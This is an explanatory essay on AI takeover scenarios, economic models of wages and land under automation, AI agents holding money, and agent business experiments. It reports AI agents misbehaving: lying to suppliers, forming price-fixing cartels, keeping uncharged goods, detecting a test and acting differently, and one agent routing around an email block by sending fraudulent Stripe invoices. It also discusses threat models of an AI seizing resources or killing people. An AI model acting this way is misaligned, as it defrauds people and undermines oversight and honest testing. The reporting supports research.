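Christiano thought Soares had left out the crucial question of whether an AI would care even a tiny amount about people. He also wanted numbers for how much an AI would gain by killing them, and guessed between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. The main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since the AI would have to expand slowly enough to keep Earth livable. He thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach over billions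 of years, so a year's delay would lose roughly one part in several billion of what the AI could ever reach.

Christiano argued that an AI would gain so little that even a very slight concern for people would outweigh it. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on strangers they hardly care about. He saw no reason to be confident that an AI's messy preferences would include no concern at all for the civilisation that made it. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly because of conflict.

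Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put numbers on this reasoning in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He estimated that AIs that had taken over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because someone else would reward them for it. He put the chance that this motive would exist and be strong enough at about 70%. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to harm people, he estimated that half of all people would die and that extinction was about 25% likely. He later became somewhat less hopeful about deaths from industrial expansion. He called the notes low-effort, and the figures are one person's guesses about systems that don't exist yet.

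One reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that slight concern need not lead to any spending at all. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. He buys only peaches. Two simple formulas show what is at stake. Let a be the resources the AI keeps for its own projects and p what it leaves to people, out of a total X. If its utility is

U = a + k·p,

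with k less than 1, the best choice is p = 0, even if k is 0.99. If its utility is instead

U = (1 − w)·ln a + w·ln p,

the best choice is p = wX, a fixed fraction of whatever it has. With w at one billionth and X equal to the Sun's output, people would get about twice the sunlight that now reaches Earth. So people's survival could depend more on the form of the AI's concern than on its strength. Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that pays small costs when they come up, which he thinks fairly natural because humans show it. His critics replied that AIs needn't resemble humans in this respect. No experiment has settled which form a superintelligence's preferences would take.

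Soares also argued that getting an AI to care even a little, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to care properly. He thought an AI might care about something similar to humans and replace the real ones with an improved version. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that an AI willing to pay one dollar for your survival would not save you if it were dismantling the Earth, because air and food would then be expensive.

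An AI competing with other AIs would give up much more by protecting people. Suppose two equally large AI economies each double every month, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival is then twice its size, and if both go on growing at the same rate, the one that paused ends up with a third of all resources instead of half. It has lost a third of its share, while a lone AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources from the same delay. If the economies doubled once a year, the AI that paused would lose about 3% of its share. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, but Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for long fights over resources.

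### Bargains with a stronger party

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them because it wants what they make. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes the AI is indifferent, acquisitive and strong enough to control any other AIs it creates, which Gans's paperclip maker was not. The AI wants zinc, which people produce. If it takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce more next year, so it may do better by taking only part, as a ruler does with a tax.

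Call the yield from taking everything S, the yearly yield from taxing T, and the yearly yield after people have lost everything s. Let δ be how much the AI values next year's zinc relative to this year's. It prefers taxing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100 tonnes, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could make them more predatory.

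People do better still if they can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less, because each AI then has to limit what it takes. Even an AI that has only one chance to take from people may pay them in advance, since people who expect to be robbed will produce only what they need to live. In Thompson's account, people fare worst if the AI cares only about the present and they can't punish it or leave.

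These results depend on s being small, which is true while the AI relies on human industry. If the AI could remove people and run machines on the same land, s might be 50 tonnes a year. With T still at 40, δ would have to be at least 1.2, but in the model it is always below 1. A patient AI would have even more reason to seize the land. Thompson argues that people would keep a comparative advantage in dull work, because the AI's computing power would have better uses. But this holds only if the AI can't cheaply build something else to do that work.

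Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the idea that trade in general would protect people's share. The theory of comparative advantage says that two countries can both gain from trading even if one of them is better at making everything. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that one country takes the other's land. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if humanity could buy its sunlight back, because it would have to produce more value with that sunlight than a superintelligence could. Horses were useful until cars replaced them, and most of their fodder then went to other uses.

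Greenblatt suggests that an AI might keep people alive in case it one day meets aliens who would reward it for doing so. It might also reason that distant civilisations it could never contact would treat similar AIs better if it spared its makers, an idea known as acausal trade. Soares accepts that an AI might save records of people's brains to sell to aliens. But a buyer might want the records for study, rather than living people who still have a planet, and no one knows whether any buyers exist.

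### Which premises carry the argument

The argument that an AI would seize people's share rests mainly on the AI's strength and its indifference to people. A strong, indifferent AI would take anything worth even slightly more to it than the effort of taking it. That effort shrinks as the AI gets stronger, so the abundance of resources in space would only delay the seizure. Limited goals would protect people only if every AI strong enough to seize things, and every successor those AIs built, had such goals.

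Whether an AI is perfectly indifferent to people matters so much because the human share is so small. If sparing people takes less than a billionth of a lone superintelligence's resources, then V is tiny by its standards, and a W only slightly larger than V reverses the decision. Soares and Christiano largely agree about what a perfectly indifferent AI would do, but they disagree about how likely an AI is to be perfectly indifferent. Nobody has evidence from a system anywhere near as capable as a superintelligence.

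If the AI is weaker than the argument assumes, people can still punish theft, and the AI may stop before it has seized everything, as in the example where strength required a lot of resources. But by then weaker holders would have lost their resources, and an AI that still had reason to fear people would have more reason to kill them.

If the AI cares slightly about people, they may survive without keeping what they own. Greenblatt points out that an AI could ruin the oceans and the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, or could scan their brains and run them as software using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. It would leave people their land, metals and sunlight only if it cared enough about their way of life or their ownership to give up those resources in the early years, when Earth's resources would be worth the most to it.

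## Losing resources through prices, without any force

An AI could obey every law and still end up with the resources people need to live, by paying more for them. If this raised the price of bread, a family that couldn't afford the new price would go without.

Markets have deprived people of resources before. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives two examples. Farms use most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, local water or land went to serve richer buyers far away. Higher household electricity bills near data centres are a mild example of the same effect.

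For AI to price most people out of food and energy, their incomes would have to fall far behind the prices of both. Most adults depend on wages, their own or a relative's, so the outcome depends largely on what would happen to wages if machines could do the same jobs.

### A machine that works on 20 watts

Suppose a person needs 100 watts of food energy to stay alive, which is close to the real figure, and a machine can do the person's work on 20 watts. Suppose also that energy is the only scarce input and costs $1 per kilowatt-hour, whether as food or electricity. The person's food then costs $2.40 a day and the machine's electricity costs $0.48.

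If the wage is $2.40 a day and a machine costs $0.48 a day, an employer saves $1.92 a day by replacing a worker with a machine. Employers keep adding machines, and people who want to keep their jobs have to accept less, until the wage falls to $0.48 and a person costs the same as a machine. That wage buys 20 watts, a fifth of the least a person can live on. A change in the price of energy doesn't alter this, because the wage and the cost of food change in the same proportion.

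If all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long. Some workers die, the rest become harder to replace, and wages recover. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that machines would remove this floor, because they could fill the vacancies for a wage that covered only their energy.

The example treats the machine as free to build, but for now most of the cost of machine work is hardware. Binder's $425,000 AI server uses only about $8,000 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The example also assumes a machine that can do a whole human job on 20 watts, and no such machine exists today. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't rule such a machine out, but each processor in Binder's server accounts for about 1,500 watts and would have to do the work of 75 people to match the example. Finally, the example assumes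 that customers don't care who does the work, that nobody taxes or restricts the machines, and that people have no income except wages.

The example may understate how far wages could fall, because it gives food and electricity the same price even though food needs far more land. A good wheat field yields about a third of a watt of food energy per square metre, averaged over the year, compared with about 10 watts for a solar farm. Feeding one person on wheat therefore takes about 300 square metres, while running the machine takes 2. If land were the scarce input, the wage could in principle fall below 1% of subsistence.

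Something similar happened to horses in the United States, where the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull things, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Stables took up urban land and horses took up people's time, and both were worth more in other uses once there were motor vehicles. Smith argues that feed mattered less, since it had become cheaper.

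### Korinek's model of people and machines

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, built a model in which people and machines share a limited output that they both help to produce. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops the usual distinction between people, who consume, and machines, which people own, and treats both as "entities" that absorb goods and supply labour. As he told the Darden School of Business, "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but the economic function is the same. He regards large technology companies as early examples of artificially intelligent agents because they absorb a great deal to maintain and improve themselves and their shareholders have little control over them.

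Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, gives a simplified version. Write h for humans and m for machines. There are N of each kind, and together they supply labour L with productivity A. Each person or machine absorbs a quantity x of goods. There is also an irreproducible factor T, an input such as land that nobody can make more of. Total output is

Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T).

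The market clears when people and machines together absorb exactly what the economy produces:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y, where X = xN for each kind.

Next year's number of each kind depends on how much each one absorbs:

N′ = G(x) · N.

Subsistence is the value of x at which G equals 1 and the population stays constant. A population that absorbs less than this shrinks, whether of people or machines. The market-clearing equation holds even while people starve, because prices rise until people's demand falls far enough.

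An invented island shows how the model works. In Korinek's own worked example, human and machine labour simply add up, and landowners receive a fixed share of output as rent. Take that share to be half, and let L workers of either kind produce

Y = 4,000 · √L watts

of usable power, as food or electricity. The wage is what the last worker adds, which is 2,000/√L watts. The island has 400 people who each need 100 watts, and then machines arrive that do the same work on 20 watts each. Owners keep adding machines until the last one adds only the 20 watts it uses, which happens when people and machines together number 10,000.

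| | Before machines | With 9,600 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 80 kW | 400 kW |
| Wage | 100 W | 20 W |
| Total land rent | 40 kW | 200 kW |
| Income per person if all 400 share the land equally | 200 W | 520 W |
| Income per owner if 100 people own all the land | 500 W | 2,020 W |
| Income of a person without land | 100 W | 20 W |

The machines make the islanders 2.6 times as rich on average. Everyone gains if everyone owns land, but if 100 people own all of it, the other 300 starve, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

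The machines in the table use up everything they earn, and the rent goes to people. Korinek says this can be described either as people owning the machines or as the machines being "emancipated but broke". At the opposite extreme, the machines also receive the rent and spend it on more machines. Their number grows to 40,000, they use all 800 kilowatts of output, and the wage falls to 10 watts. No people are left on the island, but the economy still works. Korinek uses this case to argue that business does not need human customers, contrary to common belief, because machines that buy electricity and spare parts also provide demand.

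Such an economy requires machines that can do every necessary job, including making their own replacements, and that produce at least as much as they use up. The formula assumes that machines can do every job, because it treats machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour, but nobody has shown this in practice.

Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, the human wage and the human population both tend towards zero in the long run, with three exceptions. People can survive if they keep all the rent, which Korinek equates with AI having no property rights, if machines have no use for the land and other irreproducible factors that go into what people consume, or if machines need some product that only human labour can make. Machines do need human labour today, though robots could end that. It is hard to think of anything people live on that machines would have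 no use for, since even cloudy farmland can hold solar panels. Most of the long-run protection would therefore have to come from ownership.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists doubt that wages would collapse, often citing comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other valuable work to do it than someone else would. Even the person who is worst at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

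Smith applies this to medicine. In his example, one gigaflop of computing power can produce either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can produce $200 worth of care. Having the AI treat the patient yields $1,000 an hour, while having it do the engineering and the doctor treat the patient yields $2,200. The doctor therefore keeps the job, even though the AI can produce five times as much care per hour.

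This depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose builders add so much that the gigaflop rents for $50 an hour. A patient can then get $1,000 worth of care for $50, so he won't pay a human more than $10 for $200 worth. The doctor still has her comparative advantage, and both sides are still better off trading than not trading. But her wage has fallen by up to 95%, and nothing in the theory prevents it from falling below what she needs for food.

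Most of the replies to Smith make this point. Epoch AI's essay argues that comparative advantage is consistent with arbitrarily low wages, so it can't show that people would earn enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that fail once AI is strong enough.

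Smith had already argued that computing power would stay expensive however much of it people built, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. Chip factories also get more expensive with each generation. But if computing power rents for far more than it costs to provide, companies have a reason to build more of it. The rent can stay high only if something stops them, and human wages can benefit only if that constraint limits machines and not people. A shortage of chip-making equipment would meet that condition, but a shortage of energy or land would not, because people need those too.

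Smith accepts this. He wrote that if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people. His case for high wages therefore depends on a bottleneck in making computers. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he said readers could take it as an argument for limiting how much energy and land data centres use. He recommends setting this limit by law in case there is no bottleneck, though he still thinks it might turn out to be unnecessary.

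*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), derives a similar but more general ceiling. Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. A worker's wage then approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, workers as a group still earn more than before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they produce as much as they did before AI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output, which is impossible in an efficient market.

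Restrepo notes that this proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy that is in demand in the AI economy. The island is such a case, and total wages there fall from 40 kilowatts to 8. He expects AI to ease such shortages, and shows that wages and land rents together would still rise. On the island they rise from 80 kilowatts to 208, but people who own no land receive none of the rent.

Some people could earn more than the cost of a machine because they can do something it can't. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the price of one machine, but people who are better at coordinating others can earn more. In its simulation, which has ten ordinary workers for every coordinator, the ordinary workers leave employment as the AI improves and the coordinators move into AI teams, though both groups' wages fall. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's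 Model* (2025) considers physical work, which is easy for people and often hard for computers. If essential physical tasks take enough computing power to automate, people could keep doing them for a long time and retain a share of national income.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out how wages depend on the speed of automation. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing each requires. People can do every task, and machines can do more of them as computers improve. Production needs every task, so a shortage in one limits total output.

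Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the quantity of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L the quantity of labour. Spreading each evenly over its own tasks gives K/Φ units of capital per automated task and L/(1 − Φ) units of labour per human task. Labour is the scarcer of the two, and earns more, as long as

K/Φ > L/(1 − Φ), or equivalently Φ < K/(K + L).

Once automation passes that threshold, workers are so crowded into the remaining tasks that some have to compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before automation reaches the threshold, so rising wages are weak evidence that automation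 is harmless to workers.

More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of it:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise for ever; output grows about 2% a year |
| Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
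| Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| 1% a year again, with an irreproducible factor | Peak after about 10 years; labour stops being scarce after 25 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in whether they include an input, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of output and never grows. Wages can rise indefinitely without this input, but including it leaves each new machine with less land or fewer minerals to work with, so investment slows and eventually stops. Even slow automation then overtakes investment, as long as it continues towards completion.

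In the simulations without a fixed factor, the wage starts at about 1.40 units of output and drops to 0.50 if machines can do everything. It stays there because capital can keep growing, at 18% a year, and still earn a good return. With a fixed factor, people invest only until a unit of capital earns 14% a year, which covers 10% for wear and the 4% return that savers demand. A worker does the work of one unit of capital, so the wage ends up at 0.14, about a tenth of the starting wage in the other simulations. As in the example of the 20-watt machine, the wage falls to the cost of a machine that does the same work, but here that is the cost of owning the machine rather than of its electricity.

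The fixed factor represents some real resources better than others. Copper is a poor fit, since miners can open new deposits and manufacturers can switch to aluminium. Land and the planet's capacity to shed waste heat fit better. The simulation also leaves out technical progress beyond automation. When Korinek and Suh let AI speed up research, the returns to every input rise, including wages. They also find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

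In Epoch AI's essay, Matthew Barnett expects progress to support wages for many years but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress runs out, scarce land and energy would push wages down. Barnett guesses, without using a model, that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

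### When the stronger side does not want to trade

The models so far assume that machines and people trade with each other. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that very unequal agents may not trade at all, because the weaker side would never get back the money it spent.

They begin with two agents, A and B. Agent A gets a units of benefit for each dollar it spends on its own products and b units for each dollar it spends on B's. It spends a fraction p of its money with B, and B spends a fraction q of its money with A. In the long run, A holds a fraction q/(p + q) of all the money, so its benefit per period is

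V = [q/(p + q)] · [pb + (1 − p)a].

Suppose B spends everything with A, so that q = 1. If A also spends everything with B, each holds half the money and A gets b/2. If A buys only from itself, it ends up with all the money and gets a. So A gains by trading only if b is at least 2a. Cai and colleagues show that the agents trade in an equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its own spending, only if both at least double their benefit per dollar by buying from each other.

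If there are two powerful AIs and two people, and every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person, the AIs have no reason to buy from people. People would lose their money for good if they bought from the AIs, so they buy only from each other or provide for themselves. The AIs are therefore of no economic use to people, which explains the paper's title.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The amount of money is fixed, each agent always spends the same fractions of its money in the same places, and only the long-run average counts. Above all, a dollar always buys the same benefit from a given seller. In a real market, a baker whose bread nobody wanted would cut the price until it was worth buying. Comparative advantage works through such price changes, which the model doesn't allow. The result is therefore weak evidence that trade would stop, but it does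 show that buyers may have good reason to avoid a cheaper supplier who buys nothing in return.

Even if trade with AI stopped, people would not necessarily be worse off than they are now. They could go on baking and building for each other, as in Restrepo's zone without AI, if they still had the fields, mines and power stations they needed. But the model does not include land, and an AI with no use for people's work might still want to buy the land they work on.

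### Owners and workers

On the island, the machines cut everyone's wage by the same amount. Whether a person grew rich or starved depended on whether he owned land. A person with a wage of 20 watts needed another 80 watts of rent to survive, which he could get from about a sixth of an equal share of the land.

The same reasoning partly supports a hopeful view of automation. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree that wages may fall below subsistence, but expect most people to become much better off because they also have income from investments and other sources. The three run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The conclusion is sound for anyone with enough investments. But by common estimates, the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, and many of them own nothing that would earn rent in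 a machine economy.

Rents might also fail to rise. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods cheap while land stays scarce. Total land rent rises only if people spend less in total on the cheap goods, which leaves them more to spend on land. If lower prices lead people to buy so much more of these goods that they spend more on them in total, rent falls. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and the writing, and says that a final human check of the proofs was still to come, though this result follows from a few lines of algebra. The model also leaves out machines that consume for themselves, like those on the island, which would add their own demand for land.

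In Song's model, how much land a person can use depends on both their money and how much land they own. If people divide their remaining spending equally between land and everything else, someone with 1% of the spending money and no land can use 0.5% of the land, while someone with 1% of both can use 1%.

Owning property protects people only partly. A family with a house but no farmland still has to buy food. Where property tax follows market value, a bidding war for land could raise a farmer's tax bill beyond what the crops can cover. An owner can also sell too early and spend the money. Korinek proposes addressing this by reserving some property for people and attaching restrictions, such as letting them use land but not sell it. He also suggests paying everyone a regular subsistence income and steering technology towards kinds that compete less with people. Restrepo suggests treating computing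 power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

Such measures would give people who have only their labour a claim on land or machines, or on the income from them. Governments could arrange this most easily while they can still tax the owners, and before AI systems accumulate property of their own.

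## How AI systems hold and spend money

Whether AI systems can accumulate property depends partly on what it means to own money, which can be any of three things. Control is the practical power to spend it. Legal title is ownership that a court will recognise and enforce. Benefit belongs to the person or purpose the money is there to serve. Someone who spends her own wages on herself has all three, but they often come apart:

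| Money | Who can spend it | Who has legal title | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child's trust fund | The trustee | The trustee | The child |
| A company's bank account | The treasurer | The company | The company |
| Coins in a digital wallet after a thief copies the key | The owner and the thief | The owner | The owner |
| A shopping agent's budget | The agent and its owner | The agent's owner | The agent's owner |

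AI systems already control money in some cases. Businesses are trying out "agentic wallets", accounts from which an AI agent can pay bills or trade without asking for approval. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, a law firm's guide for such businesses, Hoppe (2026) explains that under American law an AI can manage assets but can't own them, and that someone else is responsible for what it does with them.

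It is harder to say what benefits an AI than what benefits a child. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, soniafpearson points out that an agent is a loop of code that calls a language model. One loop can call several models, and one model can run in many loops, each with different memories. If someone sets money aside "for the agent", it isn't obvious which of these the money is for. In a looser sense than the legal one, money benefits an AI whenever it pays for the computers the AI runs on or for something the AI is trying to achieve.

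### What a wallet key does

A bank wants to see identity documents before it opens an account. A Bitcoin wallet needs only a number. To make one, a program picks a private key k at random from about 10⁷⁷ possible values and computes a public key

K = k · G,

where G is a point on a particular curve that every Bitcoin user shares, and multiplying means adding the point to itself k times under the curve's own rules. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from K to k. The wallet's address comes from K.

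To make a cryptocurrency payment, a program writes a message that moves coins from its address to another, and signs the message with a private key. Other computers on the network use the matching public key to check that the signer had the private key. They also check that the address has enough coins, and record the payment if both checks pass. They don't check whether the signer is a person, a company or a program, or whether it rightfully owns the coins, so any software that can read the private key can spend them.

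An AI agent doesn't get legal title to cryptocurrency by holding the key to a wallet. Suppose a florist puts $200 worth of coins in a wallet and gives the key to an agent that orders flowers for her. She owns both the coins and the flowers. If she loses her copy of the key, she still has title to whatever is left, but she can't spend it unless the agent cooperates or she can recover the key from the computer the agent runs on.

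An AI agent's control over money is often weaker than it looks, because whoever runs the computer can normally read the key to its wallet or switch the agent off. Owners can also divide control. If a wallet requires any two of three keys, an agent with one key can propose a payment but can't make it alone.

An AI that controls money without legal title to it also has fewer ways to use it. soniafpearson argues that wealth outside the legal system is partly trapped, because its holder can't use it to buy property or enforce a contract. For example, a seller could take an agent's coins and deliver nothing at little risk, because the agent couldn't sue.

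### Do agents treat money as a means?

An AI can spend money without understanding it well. To understand it well, an AI would have to know that money buys the means to a goal, keep some in reserve, earn more than it spends, and avoid being cheated.

Like Arbel and colleagues, soniafpearson expects most agents to value money because they need computing power to run. Zhang and Shang (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *AI Agent Economics*. They put AI agents in artificial worlds where the agents needed credits, which the paper calls energy, to keep running. Each of the 24 main worlds had six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasted up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 credits, paid 3 a day, and paid another 0.08 each time it called its language model. An agent that reached zero stopped permanently. Agents could earn new credits only by solving computer-security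 puzzles. Three puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 credits.

Nobody told the agents to trade or help one another, but in the 12 worlds of the main comparison they made 86 transfers, including 18 loans. In 34 cases the recipient had too little to pay the next day's charge. The transfer gave the recipient enough in 32 of those cases, and in 30 the recipient was still running after paying.

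Zhang and Shang then ran four worlds in which the agents could still see and send credits, but running out had no effect. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where credits mattered. Deleting the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents rescued each other. So the agents' behaviour depended on what credits could do, which is some evidence that they treated credits as a means to an end.

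The evidence is fairly weak, because no agent needs rescuing in a world where none can run out. Agents in the four worlds with meaningless credits also kept competing for the puzzles that earned them. They held 89 contested elections for the right to hand out puzzles, made 36 promises of access to them, and traded votes for access five times. An agent that saw credits purely as a means might have lost interest. Some of this behaviour may be imitation, because the models have read a great deal of human writing about jobs, loans and elections.

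In the worlds where credits mattered, the elections were over something valuable. A winner that could assign the puzzles gave itself a larger share than an elected figurehead got when the system assigned them at random. Inequality between the agents also increased.

### Reserves and running costs

An agent that spends more than it earns lasts only as long as its reserve. If it starts with R, earns y a day and spends c a day, it lasts

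R / (c − y) days.

In the 12 main worlds, an agent earned an average of about 1.2 credits a day and spent about 4.9, including 1.9 on calls to its language model. Starting with 38 credits, it should have lasted about 10 days, and the actual average was 11. An agent that did nothing would have lasted nearly 13 days, longer than the average agent did.

Solving one 34-credit puzzle a week would have covered an agent's spending. But the reported totals imply that at least 54 of the 62 puzzles the agents solved were the easiest kind, worth 14 credits each. The agents may have failed to cover their spending as much from lack of skill as from lack of thrift, since an agent can't know in advance that it will fail at a puzzle. Still, agents that earned so little had good reason to make fewer calls.

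Current models do much better at running a simulated shop. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, describes the test in *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent gets $500 and one simulated year to make money from a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. The location costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent can't pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so it has to trade to last the year.

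These are average final balances, with all but the smallest rounded to the nearest $100, from Andon Labs' leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), with the cost of running the model for the whole simulated year where Andon Labs gives it:

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | $104 |
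| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | $476 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

The balances don't include the cost of running the model, but GPT-6 Sol's profit would cover it more than a hundred times over. By this measure, the best models can keep a reserve and earn more than they spend, but they still make far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra made about a quarter of that.

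### Earning money from real customers

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs to put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic's staff, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

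Claudius lost money. Its largest loss came after it bought metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks the checking procedure was one of the most useful changes. A second AI agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often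 as it refused them.

Claudius never had full control of the shop's money, even in the second phase. Anthropic gave it no way to make purchases itself, so every purchase went through a human. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from people stopping bad purchases, though Anthropic doesn't say how often they did.

Agents with more freedom have done worse. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bottleneck Labs, a small research group, gave each of seven agents a computer, $300 in a real bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Together the agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent $360 of their money, while Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running the models. Each agent would have had to earn roughly $130 a day to pay for its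 own computing.

Andon Labs has since let AI models choose and run their own businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The benchmark lists 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and none was in profit. Many human businesses also lose money at first, so these losses don't show that the agents would never make a profit.

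The gap between the simulated shop and the real businesses is probably due in large part to how they get customers. In Vending-Bench, people come to the machine, and how much they buy depends on the price, weather and season. The agents in the real experiments had to find strangers who wanted something and persuade them to pay. Vending-Bench is therefore better evidence that models can manage money over a long period than that they could support themselves.

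### Fraud, from both sides

Claudius was easy to exploit. In the first phase, Anthropic's staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it agreed to stop offering discounts, then started again within days. In the second phase, staff tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. Another employee convinced it, with no evidence, that his whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job.

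Anthropic suspects that much of this came from training the models to be helpful, which led Claudius to treat customers more like friends than buyers. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also tested the system in their office. According to Futurism, the AI there started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The Vending-Bench 2 benchmark includes dishonest suppliers, who quote absurd prices or switch the terms after a deal, and the best models make money in spite of them. But suspicion can also cost a model money. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 had apparently read the paper describing the benchmark and realised it was in a test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions, so it placed only small orders, missed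 out on wholesale prices and came 12th.

Several models also cheat. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied when it told a new supplier that its old supplier's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. In another run, a supplier matched a quote that Opus 5.5 had invented. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six games in which it ran a machine alongside competitors.

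Models don't need to cheat to do well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, although it kept lying to suppliers. Because the suppliers are simulated, a lie that worked on one might not work on an experienced wholesaler.

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment did the same kind of thing to real people. One, running on the model Qwen 3.8, had been emailing strangers to offer paid reviews of their software. When its email provider blocked it, the agent sent them invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices itself. It sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work it had not done. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate sales method. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, sent $81 of unsolicited invoices.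 Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

### Truth Terminal

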